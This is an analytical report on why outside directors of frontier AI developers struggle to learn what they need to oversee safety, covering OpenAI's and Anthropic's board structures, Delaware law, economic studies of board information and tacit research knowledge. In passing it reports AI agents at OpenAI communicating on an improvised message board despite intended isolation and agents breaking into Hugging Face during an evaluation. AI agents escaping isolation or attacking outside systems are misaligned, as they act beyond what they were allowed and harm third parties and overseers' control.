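# Why frontier AI research is unusually costly for outside directors to understand

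## What outside directors must know, and what it costs them to learn it

A company's board of directors is legally accountable for how its managers run it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, oversees the company's risks, and approves its largest decisions. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a study of AI startups by two law professors (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), lists among a board's tasks hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay and budgets, and advising on long-term matters such as a sale of the company. At a frontier AI developer, one of the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems, the board also has to consider whether a new model is safe enough to release, a question few boards have had to face.

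An outside director usually means a board member who neither works for the company nor has a material tie to its management. This independence is deliberate, because someone who owes the chief executive nothing can more easily refuse them, but it also makes the company harder to understand. Outside directors usually have other jobs, and most of what they see of the company comes from the managers they oversee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), for instance, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major model releases.

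Directors of banks and airlines have the same dependence, so this report needs to explain why overcoming it is so costly in frontier AI.

### The four parts of information cost

Information cost is the time, money, access and skill a director needs to reach a sound judgment about the company. Economists have tried to measure it at ordinary companies. Its four parts are worth keeping separate because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

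Outside directors may have difficulty obtaining the facts at all. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who regard OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, says that in May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) writing to each other on an improvised message board, although the company had meant to isolate them. A director could learn of such an incident only if someone on the team thought it worth reporting upwards, or if the director happened to ask the right person.

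Directors must understand what the facts mean. Suppose a briefing paper reports that a new model completed 30 percent of a set of simulated hacking tasks. That figure is clear but nearly useless by itself. The director also needs to know whether the tasks resemble real attacks, how the previous model did, and how much effort the testers put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

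Checking means testing whether what managers report is true. If managers tell the board that safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons, someone who does not report to those managers has to try to get past the safeguards, with enough time and access to make the attempt serious.

Directors have to keep their facts current. A board may approve a model based on tests from March. By June, engineers have trained it further and connected it to new tools, so the March results no longer describe the system the company runs.

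Making one part of a director's task easier often makes another part harder. A director who finds raw test results unreadable can ask for a two-page summary, which is easier to understand. But whoever wrote the summary chose what to leave out, so the director now has more to check. If managers hand over everything instead, nobody can accuse them of hiding a result, but the board won't find it among so much material.

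### Information gaps and shared ignorance

When a director's question goes unanswered, the cause may be an information gap, where someone inside the company knows the answer but the board does not, or shared ignorance, where nobody inside or outside the company knows it. The two can look identical to a director. A report from someone who knows the answer closes an information gap, but a longer report does not help when nobody knows.

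Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit in September 2026. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) called his own forecast "extremely uncertain" and thought anything from several months to several years was possible. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three, but said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. He may well learn a great deal on the board, but not when AI research will be fully automated, since no file at OpenAI contains that date.

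Most real cases mix the two conditions. The team that noticed the message board knew a fact that others didn't, but by the advocates' account the company did not understand its significance at the time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own systems were responsible. During that week a director could have questioned every executive without learning this. Not For Private Gain nevertheless judges the attack foreseeable, in part because OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27. If that is right, some of what looked like shared ignorance was scattered knowledge, and a person who asked for all the pieces at once might have put them together. I would still keep the distinction, though it is blurry in practice.

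When neither the directors nor the researchers know the answer to a question, the board can still pay for research, hold back a release until the researchers have an answer, or knowingly accept the risk. Reporting helps only by making the directors aware that nobody knows. If staff know that their tests could miss a dangerous ability and do not mention it, the directors are likely to take their silence as reassurance.

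### Knowing, being willing and being able

A fully informed director may still fail to act, for reasons that have nothing to do with information.

Outside directors may lack independence from the company they oversee. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, both run companies that are OpenAI customers, as Not For Private Gain points out. Nothing public shows that this has affected either man's judgment. But a director in that position could understand every evaluation and still hesitate to make a decision that hurt the company's business, and more briefings would not change that.

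The other reason is a lack of power, which OpenAI's board discovered in November 2023. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid" with it and so hindered its work. This complaint concerned an information gap, and the board had the legal authority to act on it. Three days later, as Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, under a new board. A board with better evidence, and more willing to publish it, might have kept more of the staff on its side. Even so, the employees' ability to leave defeated the decision, and more reporting to directors would not have removed that ability.

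### Who oversees safety at the main developers

OpenAI has the most elaborate arrangement. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Each has its own board, and the Foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments.

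The two boards consist largely of the same people. OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all but one also sat on the company's board. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Vélez and Vince then joined both boards. The overlap means directors don't have to wait for information to pass from one board to the other, but it weakens independence because the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

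Safety falls to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee in September 2024, the year in which Altman stepped down from it, the company named four members: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Christiano's arrival, which the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026, makes five if all four of them remain. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee has these powers and rights:

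- It oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment, with an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area.
- It can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair receives everything that the company's board regularly receives, and anything further that it receives on safety and security.

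The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) match these on halting releases and the chair's access. Both agreements also require the company's directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter would not tell O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Under oath in May 2026, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. Part of the committee's influence therefore comes from asking questions and making the company wait until it has answered them.

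However, the chair's right to receive what the company's board receives does not cover facts that managers never send to that board. A wider clause in the California memorandum obliges the company to provide the Foundation with the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. This is a strong right on paper, but how the Foundation has used it is not public.

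The agreements also called for a second director, within a year, who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who is only an observer at the company, appears to satisfy the Delaware wording, which calls for two such directors including the chair. But the California wording is "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so a strict reader could still object.

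Anthropic has a check further removed from the company, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove the holders of four of the board's seven seats. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk but does not run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in Anthropic's stock market filing that gives the trust the power to dismiss the chief executive directly, so trustees who wanted to do so would have to work through the directors they elect.

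The trust's four seats on Anthropic's seven-seat board are a majority only when all four are filled. One was empty in early October 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the charter at that time let the chief executive break a tied vote. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the founders now effectively control the other three seats, and the trust can end if all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model for further tests. This concern is about power, so better-informed trustees would still face it.

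At Google, Meta and xAI, the AI developer is part of a larger group. Google's parent is Alphabet, and xAI has merged with the rocket company SpaceX (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). The directors responsible for AI at these groups are also responsible for search advertising, social networks or rocket launches, which leaves them less time for AI. News of a troubling test result must also pass through more layers of management before it reaches them.

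### What Delaware law gives a director

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law bears on information cost in two places.

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives a director the right to examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the corporation refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the corporation has to prove that the purpose is improper. This right is a powerful way to get missing information, at least when the director knows roughly what to ask for. But directors have it only at the corporation whose board they sit on. Kolter and Christiano are directors of the Foundation and only observers at the company, so their access to the company's records depends mainly on the October 2025 commitments and the contracts behind them.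 Anthropic's trustees are not directors either, and the agreement that governs their trust is not public.

Under Section 141(e), a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on reports from officers, employees or experts, provided that the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. Gesser, Juergens and Regner explain in *Board Oversight of AI* that this gives directors a defence when they are sued for lack of care. The rule is sensible, since no board could function if its members had to repeat every engineer's work. But it also makes leaving a report unchecked legally safer. The protection doesn't make the report more accurate, and a director can lawfully rely on an expert who is honestly guessing because nobody knows the answer.

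The same lawyers doubt that appointing a single AI expert solves the problem of understanding. Other directors may defer to the expert and stop learning for themselves, and candidates with deep knowledge often have investments or business ties in the industry. The lawyers are writing for companies in general, and they think very few need such a director. A company whose main product is a frontier model is surely one of the few, but the risk of deference remains, and it may be greater because there are more matters on which to defer.

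Neither section helps a director understand a document. Before and during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An OpenAI director who wanted them could ask for them, and could go to court if managers refused. The director would then have text that AI systems had written for one another, and would still need someone to explain which parts mattered.

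## What studies of ordinary companies show about informed and uninformed boards

Outside directors commonly struggle to understand the companies they oversee, and an OpenAI director with 70,000 agent messages and nobody to explain them is an extreme case. Economists have studied whether this problem affects company performance. The much-cited *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that outsiders could learn about easily, and worsened it where learning was difficult. If the same holds at frontier AI developers, adding independent directors could make their boards worse. However, later work has weakened the statistical evidence for the finding, which also concerns only financial performance.

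### Why an outsider who knows little can do harm

It is easy to see why an uninformed director might be useless, but less obvious why one would do damage. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, offer a model of this. A board has to choose the scale of the company, s, which could stand for any strategic decision. The best scale is a + p. Insiders learn a in the course of their work. Outsiders can work out p by applying their general expertise to the company, but this takes effort. Profit is then

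π = π₀ − (s − (a + p))²

where π₀ is the most the company could earn. Missing the best scale by 2 units costs 4, and missing it by 4 units costs 16.

Insiders benefit personally from running a bigger company, so even with full information they would choose a scale of a + p + b instead of the profit-maximising a + p, which costs shareholders b². Outsiders want the profit-maximising scale but may lack the information to find it. Harris and Raviv treat the effort outsiders need to get that information as a measure of how unusual the company is, that is, how hard it is to apply general business lessons to it.

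Suppose for simplicity that the two sides tell each other nothing. Insiders know a but have to guess p, so their decision has an expected loss of b² + σ²ₚ, where σ²ₚ is the variance of p (how widely it varies around its average). Uninformed outsiders have to guess both, so their expected loss is σ²ₐ + σ²ₚ. They therefore decide better than insiders only if b² is greater than σ²ₐ, meaning that the managers' bias adds more to the expected loss than not knowing a does.

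In the full model, insiders and outsiders share information, but each side withholds some because their interests differ. The side that controls the board can also delegate a decision to the other. Insider control can give outsiders a stronger reason to study the company, because insiders will not delegate a decision to uninformed outsiders, whereas outsiders in control can decide without having learned anything. Adding more outsiders also has a drawback, since each can leave the studying to the others. Harris and Raviv conclude that shareholders sometimes do better with insiders in control, even though insiders are biased.

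Suppose a board can only approve or reject projects, and managers bring it ten in a year. Eight would earn $10 million each and two would lose $15 million each. The managers know which are which, but they want all ten because every project makes the company bigger. If the board approves everything, the company makes $50 million. It would have made $80 million without the two bad projects, so the managers' self-interest has cost it $30 million.

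Now suppose an outside director rightly distrusts the managers but cannot tell good projects from bad, and blocks five at random. On average, those five include one bad project and four good ones. Blocking them avoids $15 million in losses but gives up $40 million in profits, so the company's total profit falls from $50 million to $25 million. A director who could tell the projects apart would block only the two bad ones, and the company would earn $80 million.

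The director in this example is making a mistake. The projects are worth $5 million on average, and a director who knew that would approve them all. By Harris and Raviv's reasoning, it would then not matter who controls the board, because uninformed outsiders would go along with the managers. The veto does harm when directors also do not know the odds, or when they fear blame for approving a bad project more than for rejecting a good one.

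Blocking projects without understanding them can also be the right policy. If six of the ten were bad, approving everything would lose $50 million, and a director who blocked them all would avoid that loss. Harris and Raviv describe a model by Gillette and colleagues in which the average project loses money and uninformed outsiders hold a veto. In the model, either the outsiders reject everything or only the good projects go through. In laboratory experiments, only the good projects went through the great majority of the time. An uninformed veto is therefore worth having when bad proposals are common or costly enough.

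So far, managers' willingness to share information has depended on how much they want a bigger company. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, whose model Harris and Raviv also summarise, add the fear of being judged. A board needs to hear what managers know to advise them well, but the same information helps it decide whether to discipline them. Managers who expect close monitoring therefore share less, and the board's advice gets worse. A board may do better by committing not to use what managers tell it when it evaluates them, even though this makes it friendlier to management than shareholders might like.

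Adams and Ferreira also use the model to discuss the two-board systems common in Europe, in which one board monitors and the other advises. OpenAI has two boards, but mostly the same people sit on both, so an executive who confides in one has in effect told the other.

### What happened when US companies had to add outsiders

These theories are hard to test because boards and performance affect each other. For example, a company in trouble may appoint more outside directors to reassure its investors. Someone comparing companies would then associate outside directors with poor results that the directors did not cause.

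A change in the law offered a way round this problem. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required a listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2003, regulators approved stock exchange rules that also required a majority of the whole board to be independent. Many companies already complied, but the rest had to change their boards regardless of their results. What happened to those companies afterwards should therefore be better evidence of the effect of outsiders than an ordinary comparison.

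*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007), an early draft of the article, gives the study's design and detailed estimates, which may differ from the published ones. The data cover 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36 percent of them did not meet the later audit committee requirement. The economists first estimated that failing the requirement in 2000 raised a company's share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points by 2005. They then used only this predicted part of the change in boards to explain how performance changed over the same period. This is an instrumental variable method, and the instrument is whether a company failed the requirement in 2000. The method works only if failing the requirement affected later performance solely through the board.

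Nobody can observe directly what it costs a director to understand a company. Duchin and colleagues turned instead to securities analysts, who study listed companies from outside and publish forecasts of their earnings. They used three measures:

- The number of analysts who follow the company, adjusted for its size. More analysts should mean that more information is available.
- The error in the analysts' forecasts, meaning the gap between their average forecast and the earnings that the company then reported.
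- The disagreement among the analysts, meaning how widely their forecasts spread.

They combined the three into an index from 1 (easy to learn about) to 3 (hard). They measured performance by return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns), the return on its shares, and Tobin's Q (the company's market value relative to the book value of its assets). The estimates below are for a rise of ten percentage points in the share of outside directors, roughly what the law caused at companies that had to change.

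| Performance, 2000 to 2005 | Low information cost | High information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Tobin's Q | 19 percent higher | 31 percent lower |
| Return on shares | 88 percent higher | 69 percent lower |

The effects were small at companies in the middle of the index. Across all companies there was no clear effect, because the gains at some cancelled out the losses at others. This may be why earlier studies had trouble finding an effect.

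The draft also gives evidence that companies had partly adapted to the difficulty of informing outside directors before the law changed. In 1996, the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points higher at companies that were easy for outsiders to learn about than at companies that were hard to learn about. By 2005, the difference had shrunk to 2 points.

The direction of the result fits the theory, but the sizes are difficult to believe. In the draft's estimates, companies with low information cost that switch from an insider to an outsider majority have a share return 387 percent higher over five years. Few things a company does raise returns that much, and changing the makeup of its board is unlikely to. When the economists dropped the instrument and compared companies directly, the effect of added outsiders on return on assets at companies with low information cost was about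 one-sixth as large. They take this as a sign that direct comparisons are biased, but it could also mean that something is wrong with the instrument.

Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, give reasons to doubt the instrument. When they re-examined the study after making the companies that had to change comparable with those that did not, failing the rule no longer predicted a significant change in the board, so the method no longer worked. The two groups had also been on different paths before the law, which makes it risky to attribute later differences to the law. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2015) had responded to an earlier version of this critique in *Comments on 'The Trouble with Instruments'*, but Atanasov and Black kept their conclusion in the published version.

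Other research on the same rules gives little reason to expect that companies generally benefit from being required to add independent directors. Tosun found in *Changes in Corporate Governance* that return on assets and sales growth fell at companies that had to add them. Kay and Vojtech (2015) found in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* that such companies did not outperform the market. Both results are averages, so they do not show whether information cost explains the differences between companies.

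There is also some doubt about how independent the new directors were. According to *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (Bowen, 2017), some compliance was only for show, since chief executives can find ways to soften changes they oppose. Wintoki (2019) found that some companies appointed "friendly" outsiders and that this did not reduce performance, roughly as Adams and Ferreira's argument predicts.

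The pattern found in 2010 is therefore plausible, but the estimated effect sizes are unreliable. The theory behind it does not depend on the instrument, and it is hard to see how knowing less would help directors do better. But the figures in the table are too unreliable to predict how adding an independent director would affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether companies can lower the cost themselves

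A company's information cost may change, though the index treats it as fixed, like the company's industry. A company that has to work with independent directors could make itself easier to understand, either because its managers want to attract good candidates or because the new directors insist.

Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, used stock exchange rules requiring a majority of independent directors to test whether such directors make companies more open. They studied about 1,850 companies. Those without an independent majority in 2000 raised their average share of independent directors from 40 to 58 percent by 2004, while the others barely changed. For each company, they calculated the smallest change that would satisfy the rule. A five-member board with two independent directors needed one more, or 20 percent of its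 seats, while a twenty-member board with eight needed three more, or 15 percent. They used this minimum to predict how much each board would change, then tested whether larger predicted changes were associated with greater openness.

Armstrong and colleagues' main measure comes from share trading. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, and part of the difference protects them from customers who know more than they do. When outsiders are better informed, dealers need less protection. They found that the typical increase in independent directors reduced this part of the gap by about 6 percent. Managers also issued earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the company. The quality of the accounts and the fees paid to auditors did not change significantly across the whole sample.

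The rules exempted companies in which one owner held more than half the votes, so Armstrong and colleagues matched 328 exempt companies with 328 similar ones that had to comply. If some other event of those years had made companies more open, both groups should have changed equally, but the dealers' protection fell more at the companies that had to comply.

Directors can ask managers for private briefings, but Armstrong and colleagues argue that managers are unlikely to volunteer information that damages them. Public statements are more credible because auditors and analysts examine them, and false ones can lead to regulatory penalties or shareholder lawsuits. They also help directors check what they hear in private. An executive who has given investors an earnings forecast will find it harder to show the board a budget that contradicts it.

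This is the main reply to a pessimistic reading of the 2010 article. If directors' needs can make a company more open, the difficulty of informing outsiders today is not a reason to keep them off the board. But a 6 percent reduction is small, and it reflects what investors know, which may differ from what directors know. Well-entrenched managers issued less precise forecasts after the rules took effect, as one would expect if managers resist being monitored. There was also modest evidence that openness improved less where information was hard to process. Atanasov and Black say the problems they identify extend to other work on the wave of rules that Duchin and colleagues used. This study uses the same rules, so the criticism probably applies here as well.

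### Share prices as a cheap source of information

The share of independent directors on the boards of large US companies rose from about 20 percent in 1950 to about 75 percent in 2005. This rise is puzzling if outside directors are so poorly informed. Gordon (2007), in *Informative Stock Prices and Independent Directors*, attributes it partly to changes in the stock market.

Over those decades regulators and accounting bodies required companies to disclose much more, and investors spent more on analysing the disclosures. Share prices came to reflect the judgment of many people who had studied a company and traded on their conclusions. A director could judge the managers by watching the price and reading analysts' reports, without knowing the business from inside. If the shares fell steadily while competitors' shares rose, the director had reason to question the managers. Boards began to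 tie executives' pay to the share price and to consider the price when deciding whether to dismiss them. Outside directors' lack of private information therefore mattered less.

Gordon accepts that prices can depart from a company's real value for long periods, and he sees a role for independent directors in resisting the market when it overshoots. Ferreira, Ferreira and Raposo (2008) argue in *Board Structure and Price Informativeness* that an informative price may help a board monitor managers, but may also make the board less necessary, because it can prompt an outside buyer to take over a badly run company.

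Directors of an unlisted AI developer have no such price. They can look at the valuation from the last funding round, but the company and a few investors negotiated it, perhaps months earlier, and the investors relied partly on information the company chose to show them. No analysts publish quarterly forecasts that directors could compare with the company's results. An unlisted company also publishes far less information that is subject to rules against false statements, so directors have less public material to check a private briefing against.

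Anthropic's stock market listing gives its directors an easy way to check whether the managers are running the business well, and a listing would do the same for OpenAI's directors. They could see quickly, for instance, if investors thought the company was paying too much for computing power.

A listing adds much less information about safety. A share price can reflect a worrying test result only if investors learn of it and understand it. Even then, it reflects only what the result means for shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested. If an accident would destroy a company worth $1 trillion and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else, the share price in a perfectly informed market would reflect only the $1 trillion loss. The price might even rise if investors learned that the company had cut testing short to release a model sooner. And on safety matters, OpenAI's directors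 must set aside shareholders' interests, which are what its share price would reflect.

### Applying the measures to a frontier developer

The analyst measures give odd results for AI companies. Many analysts follow Alphabet and Meta, so both would probably count as easy to learn about on the first measure. But those analysts mostly forecast revenue, much of it from advertising, which does little to help an Alphabet director judge whether a test of a new model's hacking ability was demanding enough. A single index for the whole company hides the fact that some questions are harder for a director to answer than others. The measures also mainly reflect how much information is available, which is only part of the difficulty of learning about a company.

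Analysts' forecasts for a recently listed developer would probably show large errors and wide disagreement, because its revenue changes fast and analysts have little history to work from. That would put the developer in the high-cost group. However, analysts may disagree because of either an information gap or shared ignorance. Duchin and colleagues say in their draft that they are interested only in information gaps, but forecasts alone cannot distinguish the two.

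The developers also differ from the companies in these samples in who controls them. Armstrong and colleagues left out companies with more than one class of voting shares and companies where one holder had most of the votes, because the exchange rules exempted many of them. Alphabet and Meta have shares with unequal votes, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. Directors at such companies may have less power to demand openness, because they cannot count on other shareholders to support them against whoever controls the company.

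The largest difference is that the studies measure success by profit and share value over a few years, while the directors who oversee safety at an AI developer are there largely to prevent rare catastrophes. A board that delays a dangerous release reduces profit that year, and if the delay prevents a catastrophe, researchers have no event to record in the board's favour. So the finding that uninformed outsiders lower profit does not show that they make a company less safe.

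A change to the earlier example shows how a study could rate the worse board more highly. The company still has eight good projects and one that loses $15 million, but the other bad project is now a model release that normally breaks even and has a 1 in 100 chance of costing the company $10 billion, for an expected cost of $100 million. A board that approves everything now has an expected loss of $35 million a year, while one that blocks half the projects at random has an expected loss of $17.5 million. Yet in 99 years out of 100, the company would earn $65 million under the approving board and about half that under the blocking board. Over five years, even the approving company would have a 95 percent chance of avoiding the disaster, so a study of that period would probably rate its board as the better one.

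## Research knowledge that cannot be written down

A company could publish every document it has and still be hard for a director to understand, because skilled people cannot write down everything they know. Economists' measures of how hard a company is to learn about can miss this difficulty, since they are mostly based on what outsiders can read, such as earnings forecasts.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term "tacit knowledge" for skill or judgment, gained through practice, that its holder cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance, and may even believe a wrong explanation. His medical example is closer to a director's problem. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students cannot use these lists until they have learned at the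 bedside to recognise the disease in a patient. Polanyi accepted that careful study can turn part of a skill into instructions, but learners must still discover for themselves how the parts fit together.

### A laser that nobody could build from instructions

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by tracing how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, a machine that either worked or didn't. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. After announcing it, the Canadians published articles, spoke at conferences and received visitors from all over the world. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

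In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked at one. Many failed after a first visit and had to go back. Learning from a go-between who had never built the laser did not help either.

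In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. The circuit diagram shows a capacitor connected to an electrode. The capacitor is big and heavy, so someone working from the diagram naturally puts it on the bench, but then the lead to the electrode is too long for the laser to work. Visitors to another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that holds the capacitor close to the electrode.

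Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The laboratories that supplied the designs did not fully understand which features mattered, so they could not simply have written better instructions.

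Secrecy explains only the first two years of this story. A director may lack several kinds of knowledge, and each gap needs a different remedy.

| What the director lacks | Why | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | The people who have it cannot fully explain it | Time with them while they work |
| Secret knowledge | They could explain it but will not, or may not | A right of access |
| Complex knowledge | The documents exist but take training to follow | Study, or a good teacher |
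| Unrecorded knowledge | Nobody has bothered to write it down | A request for a written account |

In practice, these kinds of knowledge overlap. Laboratories rarely refused visits from the scientists Collins studied, but some only answered the questions they were asked, which kept secret anything the visitor did not know to ask about. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An executive could likewise answer a board's questions truthfully and volunteer nothing else.

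The same thing can happen when nobody is hiding anything. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls this "mismatched salience": the expert does not realise that the listener needs to hear something, and the listener does not know the right question. (His definition of tacit knowledge is wider than Polanyi's and includes some secret and unrecorded knowledge.)

### Judging a result without being able to produce it

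Tacit knowledge matters to directors even though they do not have to build anything, because they have to judge whether a test result is sound. Collins's article on sapphire shows how hard that can be.

For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time. They measured values of up to 400 million on the usual scale. Until 1999 nobody elsewhere had got much above 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figure. The measurement depends on how the experimenter hangs the crystal, because a poor suspension drains its energy. Mistakes therefore tend to make the reading too low, and hardly ever too high.

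Tests of dangerous abilities in AI models tend to underestimate those abilities. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out. Scores can also be too high, for instance if the model saw the answers in training, but a model is unlikely to complete a long hacking task by luck.

A group in Glasgow spent three weeks on a crystal that a Russian colleague had left with them. They tried 20 combinations of suspension and got no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had told them. They had not been able to tell from their readings alone whether the crystal or the test was at fault. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after a week's work together they measured more than 100 million.

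The Glasgow physicists had believed the Russian results for almost a year by then, without seeing a high reading. They had watched the Russians work and were impressed by their care. The colleague who visited Glasgow also correctly predicted that a change to the apparatus would make the reading worse.

A director who cannot judge technique can still ask evaluators to write down the score they expect before each test, then compare their forecasts with the results over several models. A poor record would be a warning that anyone could recognize, though a good one would not prove that the tests draw out a model's full ability, since evaluators can learn to predict the results of a weak test.

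### What it costs to move knowledge

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel of MIT calls technical information of any kind "sticky" when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. He defines its stickiness as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular person in a form that person can use. The cost therefore depends on who receives it. An engineer could explain a log from a training run to a colleague in minutes, whereas a retired banker might need months of teaching first.

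Information can be sticky because it is tacit or because there is a lot of it. Von Hippel cites Teece's study of 26 international technology transfer projects, in which passing on the know-how accounted for 19 percent of a project's cost on average, ranging from 2 to 59 percent. These figures cannot be converted into hours of a director's time, but they show that transferring knowledge can be expensive even when both sides cooperate fully.

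In another study, von Hippel and a colleague looked at 27 failures of factory machines. The engineers travelled between their laboratory and the factory about twice per failure on average. No single fact they needed was hard to send, but they could not tell which facts they needed until they had started to diagnose the fault. Directors have the same problem. Any sentence from a researcher's notes would fit in an email, but someone has to know which sentence to ask for.

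Von Hippel concludes that people tend to solve a problem where the sticky information is. This is a reason for a board to have a director spend a day with the evaluation team, as well as inviting the team's head to the boardroom for 20 minutes.

### What is tacit in AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says people are still better than AI at "research taste and judgment", which includes a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to give up on a method. Anthropic's employees acquire it in stages. They start by fixing problems that someone else has described, and the most senior decide what is worth working on.

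Four of these judgments matter to a board:

- **Which experiment to run.** Computing time is expensive, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Researchers have to guess which results will carry over.
- **How to read a training run.** The measurements from a run often jump or drift. Someone who has watched many runs may sense which jumps will pass and which are a reason to stop.
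- **Whether a test drew out the model's ability.** A low score may reflect the testers' lack of skill in elicitation.
- **Which internal result to distrust.** An experienced researcher may suspect a fault in the test when a score is surprisingly good.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment of this kind. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with its AI model Claude on an open-ended problem such as why a model had scored poorly on a test, took a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposal from the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and that from the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time.

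Anthropic warns that the test does not compare people and models fairly, because the company deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The judge was also one of its own models. Still, the test is a reminder that skilled researchers misjudge too, so a board that appoints one gets better guesses, but they can still be wrong.

The test does not isolate skill at elicitation. To do that, researchers would have to give the same model and tasks to evaluators with different amounts of experience and compare the scores. In the sapphire measurements, the Moscow team's results differed from everyone else's by a factor of about eight, though some of that difference may have come from the crystals. Nothing suggests that the same figure would hold for AI.

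### A score below the danger threshold

Suppose a slide tells a board that a new model completed 12 percent of the tasks in a test of hacking ability, and that the company's danger threshold is 20 percent. A lay director might ask how the previous model did and whether the team is confident. An experienced evaluator would probably ask different questions:

- How many attempts did the model get at each task? If it has a 5 percent chance of success each time, one attempt will usually fail. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, and an attacker can often try 50 times.
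- Was the score still rising when the testers stopped? If so, the 12 percent reflects their budget as well as the model's ability.
- Who read the failed attempts? A model that failed because its web browser crashed has not shown that it cannot do the task.
- How often did the model refuse? The test may count a refusal as a failure, although an attacker might find a way round it.
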